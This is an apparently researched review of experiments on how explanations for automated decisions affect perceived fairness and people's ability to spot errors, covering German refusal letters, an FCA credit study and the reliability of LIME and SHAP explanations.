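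Each participant read three stories, in random order, about people whose requests were refused. M, an asylum seeker from Afghanistan assigned to a reception centre in Cologne, asks to move to Hamburg, where his sister lives. L wants a place for her three-year-old daughter in a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance of home. A has a bachelor's degree in business psychology and applies for a master's course in psychology.

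The refusal came in five versions, and each participant saw the same version in all three stories. One gave no reason, and another said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. A third stated the rule, and the other two stated the rule and added either the cause of the refusal or a counterfactual explanation. Half the participants read letters signed "Meyer", and the other half read letters stating that the decision was fully automated, without human involvement. The ten resulting groups had between 408 and 436 people each.

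Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to this average compared with a refusal without reasons, after adjusting for the story and for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

| What the letter added | What it told the mother seeking daycare | Gain if a human decided | Gain if the decision was automated |
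|---|---|---|---|
| An empty reason | The applicable regulations determine who gets a place | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The rule | Places depend on capacity at the centres she chose | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule and a counterfactual explanation | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule and the cause | The centres she chose have no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

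Reasons about the individual case therefore helped most, especially when the decision was automated. Automated refusals averaged about 2.7 without reasons and about 3.9 when they gave a cause, just below the midpoint of the scale. That gain of 1.2 points is large for a sentence or two of explanation, but it only moved participants from thinking the decisions rather unfair to being roughly neutral.

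Henning and Langenbach found no reliable difference on average between causal and counterfactual explanations. They cite an earlier experiment by Warren and colleagues on drink-driving limits, in which counterfactual explanations led to more trust. In the daycare story, the causal explanation did better by about 0.4 points. This may be because the mother wanted a place near home, and the counterfactual explanation was that she could have had a place if she had wanted one elsewhere.

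Ratings of the letters that gave only the rule varied widely between stories, and the letters' wording may explain why. M's letter said that, among relatives, only spouses and minor children count. Anyone who has just read that M wants to join his sister can work out that she doesn't count. When a human had made the decision, participants rated this letter about as highly as the one that stated the cause.

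A's letter said that applicants needed a grade of 2.10 and a relevant degree as defined in section 3 of the admission regulations. Lower grades are better in Germany, where 1.0 is the best, so A's 1.90 was good enough. She was rejected because she had 8 credit points in biological psychology instead of the required 10, but participants couldn't tell this from the rule alone. They could see that she had met the one requirement they were able to check and had been rejected anyway. When a human had decided, participants rated this letter as *less* fair than the one that only mentioned the applicable regulations. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the university letters may have scored poorly because the rule was so long, but their design can't establish the cause. If the letter scored poorly because A's grade met the requirement, an authority that publishes its rule without applying it to the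 case can make a correct decision look arbitrary.

The experiment shows that people accept decisions more readily when given good reasons than when given none. No participants saw minutes, training data or code, so it can't show whether seeing the process too would make people who already have good reasons more or less accepting. Advocates of full transparency also want authorities to give reasons, so they could cite the same 1.2-point difference.

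### What an empty reason achieves

The smallest gain in the table for automated decisions, 0.30 points, may be the most important for judging the rest. It came from a letter that mentioned the applicable regulations. Every public authority is supposed to follow these, so mentioning them doesn't explain the rule, the applicant's own case or how to challenge the result. Psychologists call this a placebo explanation. Participants learned nothing about the decision from it, so better understanding can't have raised their ratings.

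The empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of a full explanation when the decision was automated (0.30 out of 1.22), and almost half when a human had decided (0.39 out of 0.82). In the university story, participants rated a human refusal with an empty reason about as highly as one that explained the missing credit points. One exception was the refugee story, where the empty reason made no reliable difference when a human had decided.

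This response may be reasonable. Henning and Langenbach point out that people can read a reference to regulations as an assurance that the authority has not acted arbitrarily, and a claimant might infer that there is a rule a lawyer could look up. But an authority can give that assurance in every case, even when it is false.

Experiments on a system the Dutch police already use produced a similar result. When someone reports being cheated in an online sale, for instance by a fake web shop, algorithms help the police assess the report, according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on explaining its recommendations. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people what to do to get the result they wanted.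 The paper concludes that explanations in any form strengthened both stated trust and behaviour that depends on trust. It suggests that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

If so, acceptance gives an authority only a weak incentive to write good explanations. Full reasons did increase acceptance more than empty ones in the German experiment, but finding the cause of a particular refusal costs money, especially when the system is complicated. A sentence about applicable regulations costs nothing and can go in every letter.

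Participants had no way of knowing whether the reason in L's letter was true. It said that the daycare centres she chose were full. The council could have sent her the same letter if it had been holding places back for its own staff, and participants would have given it the same rating. The 1.2 points therefore measure how people respond to a plausible, specific reason, whether or not it is true.

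### The gap between human and automated decisions

Participants rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones under all five versions of the letter, a difference researchers call the human–automation fairness gap. When the letter gave no reasons, the gap was almost 0.6 points, more than the increase in ratings from adding an empty reason. Participants rated an unexplained human refusal (3.2) about as highly as an automated one that set out the rule (3.1).

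Studies of courts have also found that people see AI decisions as less fair than human ones. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found this in two experiments on robot judges, and Henning and Langenbach cite their work as evidence that a right to a hearing makes automated decisions seem fairer. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people thought AI judges less fair both in their procedure and in how they treated people. In public administration, *From comparison to collaboration* (2026) reports two experiments in China, with 611 and 894 participants, in which people found human decisions more acceptable than AI decisions.

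People don't always prefer a human decision-maker. Henning and Langenbach list studies in which people preferred automated decisions in traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions. But their own participants preferred a human in university admissions when the decision letter gave no reasons, so the type of decision doesn't reliably predict which people will prefer.

Specific reasons narrowed the gap to about 0.2 points in the German experiment. It fell below 0.1 in the university story and remained between 0.26 and 0.36 in the daycare story. In the refugee story, Henning and Langenbach found no statistically reliable gap once the letter gave specific reasons, but the estimate was still around 0.2, so a small gap may well have remained. The law in some places fits poorly with these results. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, exempts some automated decisions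 from the duty to give reasons, even though reasons helped most when decisions were automated.

Besides the decision-maker, the letters also differed in whether they named anyone. The human letters carried a name, while the automated ones said that they were valid without a signature. Rationale transparency requires an authority to say who is responsible for a decision, and only the human letters came close to doing so. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the lack of anyone to hold responsible rather than a dislike of automation. Researchers could test this by adding a third kind of letter, in which a named head of department takes responsibility for an automated decision.

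In two experiments, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to judge decisions about bail, prison sentences and arbitration. Some of the decisions came from a person and some from an algorithm, while in others a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the human reviewer also eliminated the gap between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. Demir and colleagues likewise found that people viewed hybrid decisions much as they viewed human ones.

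Chen and colleagues warn that this invites "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm acceptable. A judge could approve every recommendation in a few seconds, and the court would still gain most of the acceptance that a careful review would bring. The reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, whose remaining doubts a court would miss if it looked only at average ratings.

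### Why the results disagree

Two experiments from 2025 seem to contradict each other about the effect of openness. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) surveyed 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens about automated decisions in child protection. Transparency about the algorithm raised perceived legitimacy in both groups, and so did leaving discretion to a human. Both effects were larger among the administrators, so officials may overestimate how much openness will reassure the public.

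Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found no such general benefit. They gave 929 participants four stories in which an AI system allocated resources, and varied whether the outcome was favourable and whether transparency was low, balanced or excessively high. They found evidence against any overall effect of transparency on how people saw the system. This is stronger than a failure to find an effect, because their Bayesian analysis compared the evidence for no effect with the evidence for one. They had expected the balanced level to do best, because too little information leaves people uninformed and too much overwhelms them. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system better than anything else they varied.

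This may explain part of the disagreement. Henning and Langenbach's letters were all refusals, and Grimmelikhuijsen's stories were about a refused visa and a suspicion of fraud. Those experiments tested transparency only for unfavorable decisions, while Esch and colleagues also included favorable ones. Earlier research on human decisions, which they cite, suggests that people care more about the procedure when the result goes against them. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats*, a study with 1,135 participants in China, found a related pattern. Accountability mattered most for legitimacy when AI decisions caused people losses, and effectiveness mattered more when the decisions benefited them.

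Many survey respondents seem to rate decisions by whether they got the outcome they wanted, though few would admit it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of group decisions made with AI support, quotes a participant who said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

Favourable outcomes can't fully explain an average effect near zero, though. If transparency raised losers' ratings by one point and did nothing for winners, an experiment with equal numbers of each would still show an average gain of half a point. Something else must have cancelled that gain or kept it small. Esch and colleagues also found that the effect of transparency depended on how much people saw the task as one for humans rather than machines. Benefits in some tasks may have offset losses in others, in which case the average would be a poor guide to the effect in any particular task.

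Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested several styles of explanation, such as a list showing how strongly each input had counted for or against someone. Their scenarios, which all ended badly for the person, included a loan application, a promotion at work and a frozen bank account. The style mattered mainly when the same participant saw several styles. When participants saw only one, differences between the scenarios masked any effect of style. Henning and Langenbach also showed each participant just one kind of letter, but they found large effects when they compared specific reasons with none or with vague ones. They found little difference between two kinds of specific reason. Whether people get a specific reason therefore seems to matter much more than how the authority words it.

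The meaning of "process" varied even more between experiments. Grimmelikhuijsen studied access to an algorithm. Esch and colleagues used a scale from too little information to too much, so a poor result at the top of the scale would not be evidence against moderate openness. *AI and Collective Decisions* compared several ways of reaching a group decision, including one in which participants could see how people had voted. Participants said that seeing the votes was the main thing that made the decision legitimate. A vote tally is part of the process, but anyone can understand it quickly, unlike source code or a year's worth of meeting minutes.

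An experiment on whether openness disappoints people would have to show them officials working in a disorganised way, not just tell them that the code is public. The closest precedent concerns human decisions in schools. In the vignette experiments reported in *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues found that transparency can make people more accepting of a procedure, but they called the idea of a straightforward positive relationship naive. A direct test for automated decisions would give everyone the same letter with good reasons for the decision, then show one group a tidy process, another a messy one and a third nothing more. If De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's argument is right, the group shown the messy process would be the least accepting.

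A weakness of all these vignettes is that participants lose nothing. Someone who reads about L's daughter doesn't have to tell an employer that she can't come back to work. Henning and Langenbach's data give mixed hints about how personal involvement affects ratings. Parents rated the daycare refusal about 0.15 points lower than people without children did, but people who had experience of daycare allocation, either themselves or through someone close to them, rated it about 0.2 points higher than those without it. This may be because they got what they wanted from the procedure, or because they had learned to expect less.

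### Approval of sound and flawed decisions

An authority cannot learn from these ratings whether it deserves the approval it gets. Participants in the German experiment who found a decision understandable also tended to find it fair, but both answers are impressions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 128 participants looked at charts meant to explain a model's predictions, with or without a commentary written by a language model. With the commentary, their rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust rose with it, from 3.76 to 4.01. These figures measure how well people *felt* they understood the charts, and a fluent commentary that was wrong might have produced the same gains. Testing whether explanations help people notice errors requires a different kind of experiment.

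Real understanding may even reduce trust. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* reports on 1,921 participants in 20 countries. Those who knew more about statistics trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. This is only a correlation, since statistical knowledge was not randomly assigned. Still, if the people best equipped to judge an algorithm are the most wary of it, an authority could mistake rising trust for a sign of an informed public when it indicates the opposite.

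Binns and colleagues said they were not testing how faithfully an explanation conveyed a model's logic. They also worried that some explanation styles might inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases. Henning and Langenbach wrote that the choice of reasons should not depend only, or perhaps even mainly, on perceived fairness, because reasons also have to be legally valid and practically useful.

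A better measure would compare how people rate sound decisions with how they rate flawed ones. Suppose an explanation raises the average rating of both from 3 to 4. People then accept the authority's decisions more, but they are no better at telling when it has made a mistake. If another explanation raised the rating of sound decisions to 4 and lowered that of flawed ones to 2, the average of the two ratings would stay at 3, and an experiment that reported only the average would show no effect.

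## A credit experiment on whether explanations help people spot errors

In February 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the UK, published an experiment that compared how people judged sound and flawed credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five credit card applications each, asked them which decisions were mistaken, and paid them for every correct answer.

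### Five applications and four explanations

For each application, participants read a profile that they were to treat as a true description of themselves, then a message from a lender with the result. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer that they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors. Everyone judged the same five applications, in random order, but the researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

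1. An overview of the data listed all six items the lender held: debt collection accounts, late payments, the share of credit already paid off, the share of the credit limit in use, annual income and total credit limit. Beside each item were its source and the average for past applicants. A note warned that the algorithm did not always consider everything on the list.
2. A list of features contained only the items the algorithm had considered for this applicant. It showed how important each one was and whether it had made approval more or less likely.
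3. A combination added the sources and averages to the list of features. It still left out any item that the algorithm had ignored.
4. The last version was the same combination with the algorithm's exact rule underneath.

The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers built from the FCA's credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment within 12 months. Two of its five decisions were correct. It approved an applicant with a clean record and rejected one who had four debt collection accounts and had used 96% of her credit limit.

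The other three decisions were wrongful rejections. In one, the lender's data included a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In the other two, the data were correct but the logic was flawed. One applicant earned £180,000, but the algorithm used only her single debt collection account. The other earned £280,000, but the algorithm ignored this because she had a late payment, had paid off only 2% of her credit and was using 80% of her limit.

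### How often participants judged correctly

The table shows the percentage of each group that judged each decision correctly, after adjusting for age and sex.

| Decision | Overview of data | List of features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Correct rejection | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
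| Rejection based on one item alone | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Rejection that ignored income | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| All five | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

The overview did best on average because it helped people challenge flawed logic. On the web page for the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, the researchers call it surprising that the overview did this better than explanations focused on the logic itself. The overview made wrong data slightly harder to spot, by two or three percentage points, but this difference disappeared when the lender included the rule. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference to how people judged the two correct decisions.

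Participants who challenged a decision also chose a reason from a list, which matters because the lender had warned that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of those who challenged the wrong data after seeing the overview correctly blamed the data, compared with 80% of those who had seen the list of features. Multiplying these figures by the challenge rates in the table shows that about 63% of everyone who saw the overview, and 76% of everyone who saw the list of features, both challenged the decision and gave the right reason. This difference is much larger than the difference in challenge rates alone.

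For the rejection that ignored income, the same calculation gives about 31% with the overview and 14% to 16% with the other explanations. So even with the best explanation, more than two-thirds of participants could not make the right complaint.

### Two hypotheses and one rejected applicant

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses for these results, and the applicant who earned £180,000 is a good test of both. She had no late payments, had paid off all her credit and was using 11% of her limit. The overview would show her income beside an average of £43,166. The list of features would show a single row for her one debt collection account, marked as the most important item and as having made approval less likely. The fourth group also saw the rule, to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the past 24 months.

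One is more than 0.5, so the algorithm had followed its rule. A participant who checked only this would accept the rejection. To challenge it, she had to ask whether a lender should turn away someone with such a high income because of one debt. Belton and colleagues' confirmatory information hypothesis is that people who learn how an algorithm reasons may start checking whether it followed its logic instead of asking whether that logic is good.

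The best evidence for this comes from comparing the third and fourth groups, whose letters differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule lowered the share of correct judgements of this case from 71% to 59%. The share fell less, from 36% to 31%, for the rejection that ignored income, where the rule was longer and combined four conditions. If people had struggled to take in the rule, the longer one should probably have reduced accuracy more.

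The other hypothesis is that errors may stand out more when people have less to look through. This fits the rejection based on wrong data, in which the false entry was one of six rows in the overview and the only row in the list of features. Belton and colleagues caution that the result could reverse for an algorithm that considers many features, because the other explanations had more columns than the overview.

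Salience can't explain how participants responded to the £180,000 applicant. The list of features was much shorter than the overview, but fewer people who saw the list challenged her rejection. A simpler explanation than either hypothesis may be that the overview put her income in the lender's letter, next to a much lower average. The other letters left her income out, though participants could still find it in her profile.

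The experiment didn't test a letter that listed all six items and marked which ones the algorithm had used. Such a letter would have shown the applicant that the lender knew her income and ignored it, and might have combined the advantages of the overview and the list of features.

### Confidence and accuracy

Participants felt better informed and more confident with the explanations that helped them less. Of those who saw the overview, 62% thought they had enough information, against 74% to 78% in the other groups. The share who felt confident about disagreeing with the algorithm rose from 72% to between 76% and 78%, while the average rate of correct judgements fell.

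However, people were reporting how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong. Someone could truthfully answer "very confident" and still seldom think a decision was wrong, so the result doesn't prove that people overestimated their ability to find errors. It does show that people's willingness to object is a poor guide to whether they will object when they should.

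The explanations did help people understand what would get an application approved. When the researchers asked which change would be most likely to do so, 67% of the overview group answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% of the other groups. The list of features would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know how to get a card next year, but she would also be less likely to notice that she should have got one this year.

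On another question, the rule seems to have misled people. Every letter explained that the algorithm helped staff find risky applications and did not decide alone. Only 46% of those who saw the overview understood this, compared with 34% of those who saw the rule. The rule ended with "then Reject the application", which may have suggested that no human was involved.

FCA rules require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their messages help customers make informed decisions. A lender that tested its letters by asking customers whether they had enough information would choose the letter with the rule, which got the highest rating but led to the most mistakes. Belton and colleagues therefore recommend testing what people do as well as asking them what they think. The research note gives its authors' views and does not set FCA policy.

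### How far the results go

The wrong-data case had an objectively correct answer, because participants could compare the letter with the profile. Whether the other two rejections were wrong depends on the researchers' judgement. The researchers invented applicants for whom they thought the algorithm would probably predict wrongly, so there was no repayment record to check the predictions against. An applicant who earns £280,000, has missed a payment and has paid off 2% of her credit might well be a bad risk. Some participants who accepted her rejection may have disagreed with the researchers rather than overlooked an error.

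Participants could also have scored well without reading the explanations. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every rejection would have judged four of the five decisions correctly (80%), better than three of the four groups did. The only correct rejection was an easy one, so the experiment can't show whether the overview would also lead people to challenge sound decisions in borderline cases. If most of a real lender's rejections are sound, a letter that encourages challenges could waste a lot of time.

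The researchers acknowledge that their simplified algorithm may not reflect how lenders decide, or how they explain decisions to customers. Real lenders have their own criteria, and the risk of a missed payment is probably just one of them. The researchers presented every explanation as a table, although firms often use charts for lists of features. They gave every group an explanation, because asking people to judge a decision with no information about it would have revealed little. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a letter with the rule is worse than a bare refusal.

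Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and roughly matched the UK population in age, sex and the share from ethnic minorities. The explanations had similar effects across age groups and on men and women. As in the fairness surveys, though, participants lost nothing if they wrongly accepted a refusal.

### Transparent models and unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had already found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In each experiment, everyone received the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them.

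The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom in a New York apartment, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw a simple, two-feature version of the formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions. But in the first two experiments, people who saw a formula did less to correct this inflated price than those who saw only the prediction.

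Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before learning anything about the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Evidently they could recognise the mistake once something drew their attention to it. A lender might get a similar benefit by asking applicants what they think should count before showing them the rule, though Belton and colleagues did not test this.

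### Other research on explanations and reliance

In most other experiments, participants instead make a decision with advice from an AI system, so an explanation could persuade them to follow bad advice. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between set options. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the same kind of advice without them, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Haag found no reliable difference between feature lists, counterfactual explanations and examples.

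Haag's averages combine results for good and bad advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations made people more accurate overall, but the researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

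Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found a possible reason. They asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000 and gave them advice from an AI system designed to be wrong half the time. Explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were more likely to switch to its answer, and the increase was almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong. They also considered the system more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people who held either view more strongly tended to follow more bad advice. These links are correlations, however, and people who already trusted the system may have been quicker to call it transparent.

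Explanations don't always increase reliance on bad advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the explanations picked out relevant passages and described how they supported the verdict. People who saw these explanations followed wrong advice no more often than people who saw none. The researchers suggest that pointing to evidence gives readers something to check, but add that a system could mislead people by picking evidence selectively. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the explanations didn't reduce reliance on wrong advice either, even though participants rated them as more helpful than no explanation.

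How often each format misled people also depended on their experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations were the most likely to mislead people with no experience. When the system was wrong, 73.3% of them switched to its answer after a written explanation, compared with 36.9% of people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often (59.0%). A lender that tested its letters only on its own analysts could therefore pick the format most likely to mislead its customers.

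### What an applicant needs to find an error

A short list of the entries that affected the decision lets an applicant easily check the facts about herself. To notice that the algorithm ignored her income, she needs to see what the lender knew as well as what it used. To show that the rule itself is bad, she would need to know how many people with one debt collection account and a high income repaid their loans. None of the four explanations included this information, so participants had to rely on their own judgment of who was likely to repay.

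These results make it hard to link scrutinisability to a choice between disclosing reasons and disclosing the process. The list of features is the closest to a statement of reasons, and it worked well for spotting wrong data. The overview and the rule each reveal part of the process, but the overview helped most with flawed logic and the rule did the most harm. The results also count against a simple version of de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's worry about information overload, since the explanation with the most rows led to the most accurate judgements overall.

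These results cast more doubt on the idea that officials or firms can rely on complaints to alert them to problems. Only 31% of participants who saw the rule challenged the rejection that ignored a £280,000 income. A lender that added its rule to every refusal letter might receive fewer complaints about the rule and conclude that customers thought it was fair.

The rule is still useful to a specialist looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw how heavily the formula weighted bathrooms, which let them design apartments it would overprice. An auditor could similarly read the FCA researchers' decision tree to find the branches that ignore income, then check the loan records to see whether high earners on those branches had repaid.

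## Whether the stated reason is the real one

The FCA experiment used a decision tree small enough to read, so the researchers knew which items had led to each rejection. A lender that uses a large neural network can't find the reasons by reading the model. It has to run a separate method to produce them, or have a language model write them, and the result may have little to do with what caused the rejection. An applicant couldn't tell from the letter that the stated reason was wrong, and she could spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

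### How LIME and SHAP produce reasons

A common way to get reasons out of a complicated model is feature attribution, which credits each input with a share of the result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one that needs explaining. Researchers call the simple model a local surrogate. To explain a refusal, the program makes altered copies of the application, perhaps several thousand, and gets the network's answer to each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to those answers, and gives more weight to the copies most like the original. More formally, it chooses the surrogate g that minimises

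L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, L measures how badly g imitates it, πₓ gives more weight to close copies, and Ω penalises surrogates that are too complicated to read.

LIME can reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test cases. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. But they acknowledged that no faithful surrogate may exist if the network behaves irregularly even among close copies. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits and reporting this to users.

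The explanation also depends on what counts as close. Suppose LIME has access only to the yes-or-no decisions of the lender in the earlier example. If the copies have incomes between €30,000 and €38,000, the lender accepts every copy with a clean record and refuses every copy with one missed payment, so income seems not to matter. If the incomes range from €10,000 to €60,000, income matters a great deal.

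Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a different method, SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs, and they divide the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a comparison case, called the baseline. The contribution of input i is

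φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and n is the total number of inputs. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score of an imaginary person who has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The first bracket weights that change so that the sum is its average over all the orders in which the inputs could switch.

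The applicant in the loan example has an income of €34,000 and one missed payment, and she scores 38. The baseline is someone with an income of €45,000 and a clean record, who scores 90. If we change the baseline income to hers first, the score falls from 90 to 68. If we add the missed payment first, the score falls to 60, and changing the income then lowers it to 38. Income lowers the score by 22 in either order, so its contribution is −22. The missed payment likewise contributes −30. Together they account for the whole difference of 52 points.

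Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide the difference that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input must not get less credit when its effect on the model grows. The proof applies only after somebody has chosen the baseline, so it does not guarantee one right explanation. The table shows the same refusal explained against four baselines, each a person who would have got the loan.

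| Baseline applicant | Baseline's score | Contribution of income | Contribution of the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €45,000, clean record | 90 | −22 | −30 |
| €30,000, clean record | 60 | +8 | −30 |
| €55,000, clean record | 110 | −42 | −30 |
| €45,000, one missed payment | 60 | −22 | 0 |

The formula is the same in every row, but the lender could tell the applicant that her missed payment outweighed a good income, that her income was the main problem, or that it was the only problem. All three statements are correct, because each explains her result by comparing her with a different person, but they would lead her to do different things. For example, a contribution of +8 suggests that her income is fine, although earning €6,000 more would have got her the loan.

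The result also depends on how the software treats inputs it leaves out. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the version above with one that estimates a person's expected score from only some of their details. In that second version, an input the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. When tested on a simple model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, this version credited those seven with some influence. Applied to the loan formula, it could give sex as a reason for a refusal if men and women in the lender's records had missed payments at different rates. That might help someone looking for indirect discrimination, but it would misdescribe the formula.

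### Choosing a baseline for a refusal letter

American lenders face this choice because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give refused applicants the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) looks at how a lender might select them. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but lenders may choose their own method. The interpretation's two examples are to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

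Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values with an approved applicant as the baseline. In their example, the baseline was an imaginary customer who was better than three-quarters of people on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a baseline close to the approval cutoff, because an applicant needs to know what she lacked to qualify, not how she differs from the bank's best customers.

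This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. In the loan example, someone with an income of €25,000 and a clean record scores exactly 50, and so does someone with an income of €40,000 and one missed payment. Compared with the person who has a clean record, the applicant's income contributes +18 and her missed payment −30, so only the missed payment counts against her. Compared with the person who also missed a payment, her income contributes −12 and her missed payment contributes 0. Averaging over everyone near the pass mark would give a single answer, but that answer would depend on who else had applied.

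Even with an agreed baseline, Shapley values can hide the item an applicant most needs to check. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 points to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But if the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, correcting it would lower the applicant's score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed item. A short list of features helped people find a false entry in the FCA experiment, but the list in this letter would omit the incorrect figure.

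### Disagreement between methods and between runs

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. For a program that sorted news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. The extent of the problem varies, since LIME and SHAP gave closely matching explanations for images that the researchers had divided into patches. When practitioners were asked how they would resolve such conflicts, 86% of the answers relied on an arbitrary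 rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a 2026 audit of explanations for credit risk, compared how SHAP and LIME rank the features behind a model's predictions. It found that the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranked first, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. A language model then wrote an explanation from only the top four features, although the top five accounted for just 67.4% of the total attribution.

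Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since they measure different things. It is harder to excuse a method that gives different reasons when it is rerun on the same case. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and the same cases. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The top three reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run, but savings, the state of the applicant's current account and her credit history in the second.

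The reasons changed because exact Shapley values usually take too long to compute, so the software estimates them by comparing the applicant with a new random sample of other people on each run. Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. For one type of neural network and a large credit dataset, the top reason differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top reason stayed the same about 96% of the time. Another way of choosing the comparison group gave more consistent answers, but they were often further from the answer based on all the data. A lender that checked only whether its reasons stayed the same could therefore choose a less accurate method.

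Some instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the lender retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. Suppose that income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information. Training can then produce two equally accurate models, one of which relies more on income and the other more on the ratio. A ranking that puts the same input first for both models must be wrong about one of them. The lender can instead average over many retrained models and report a tie.

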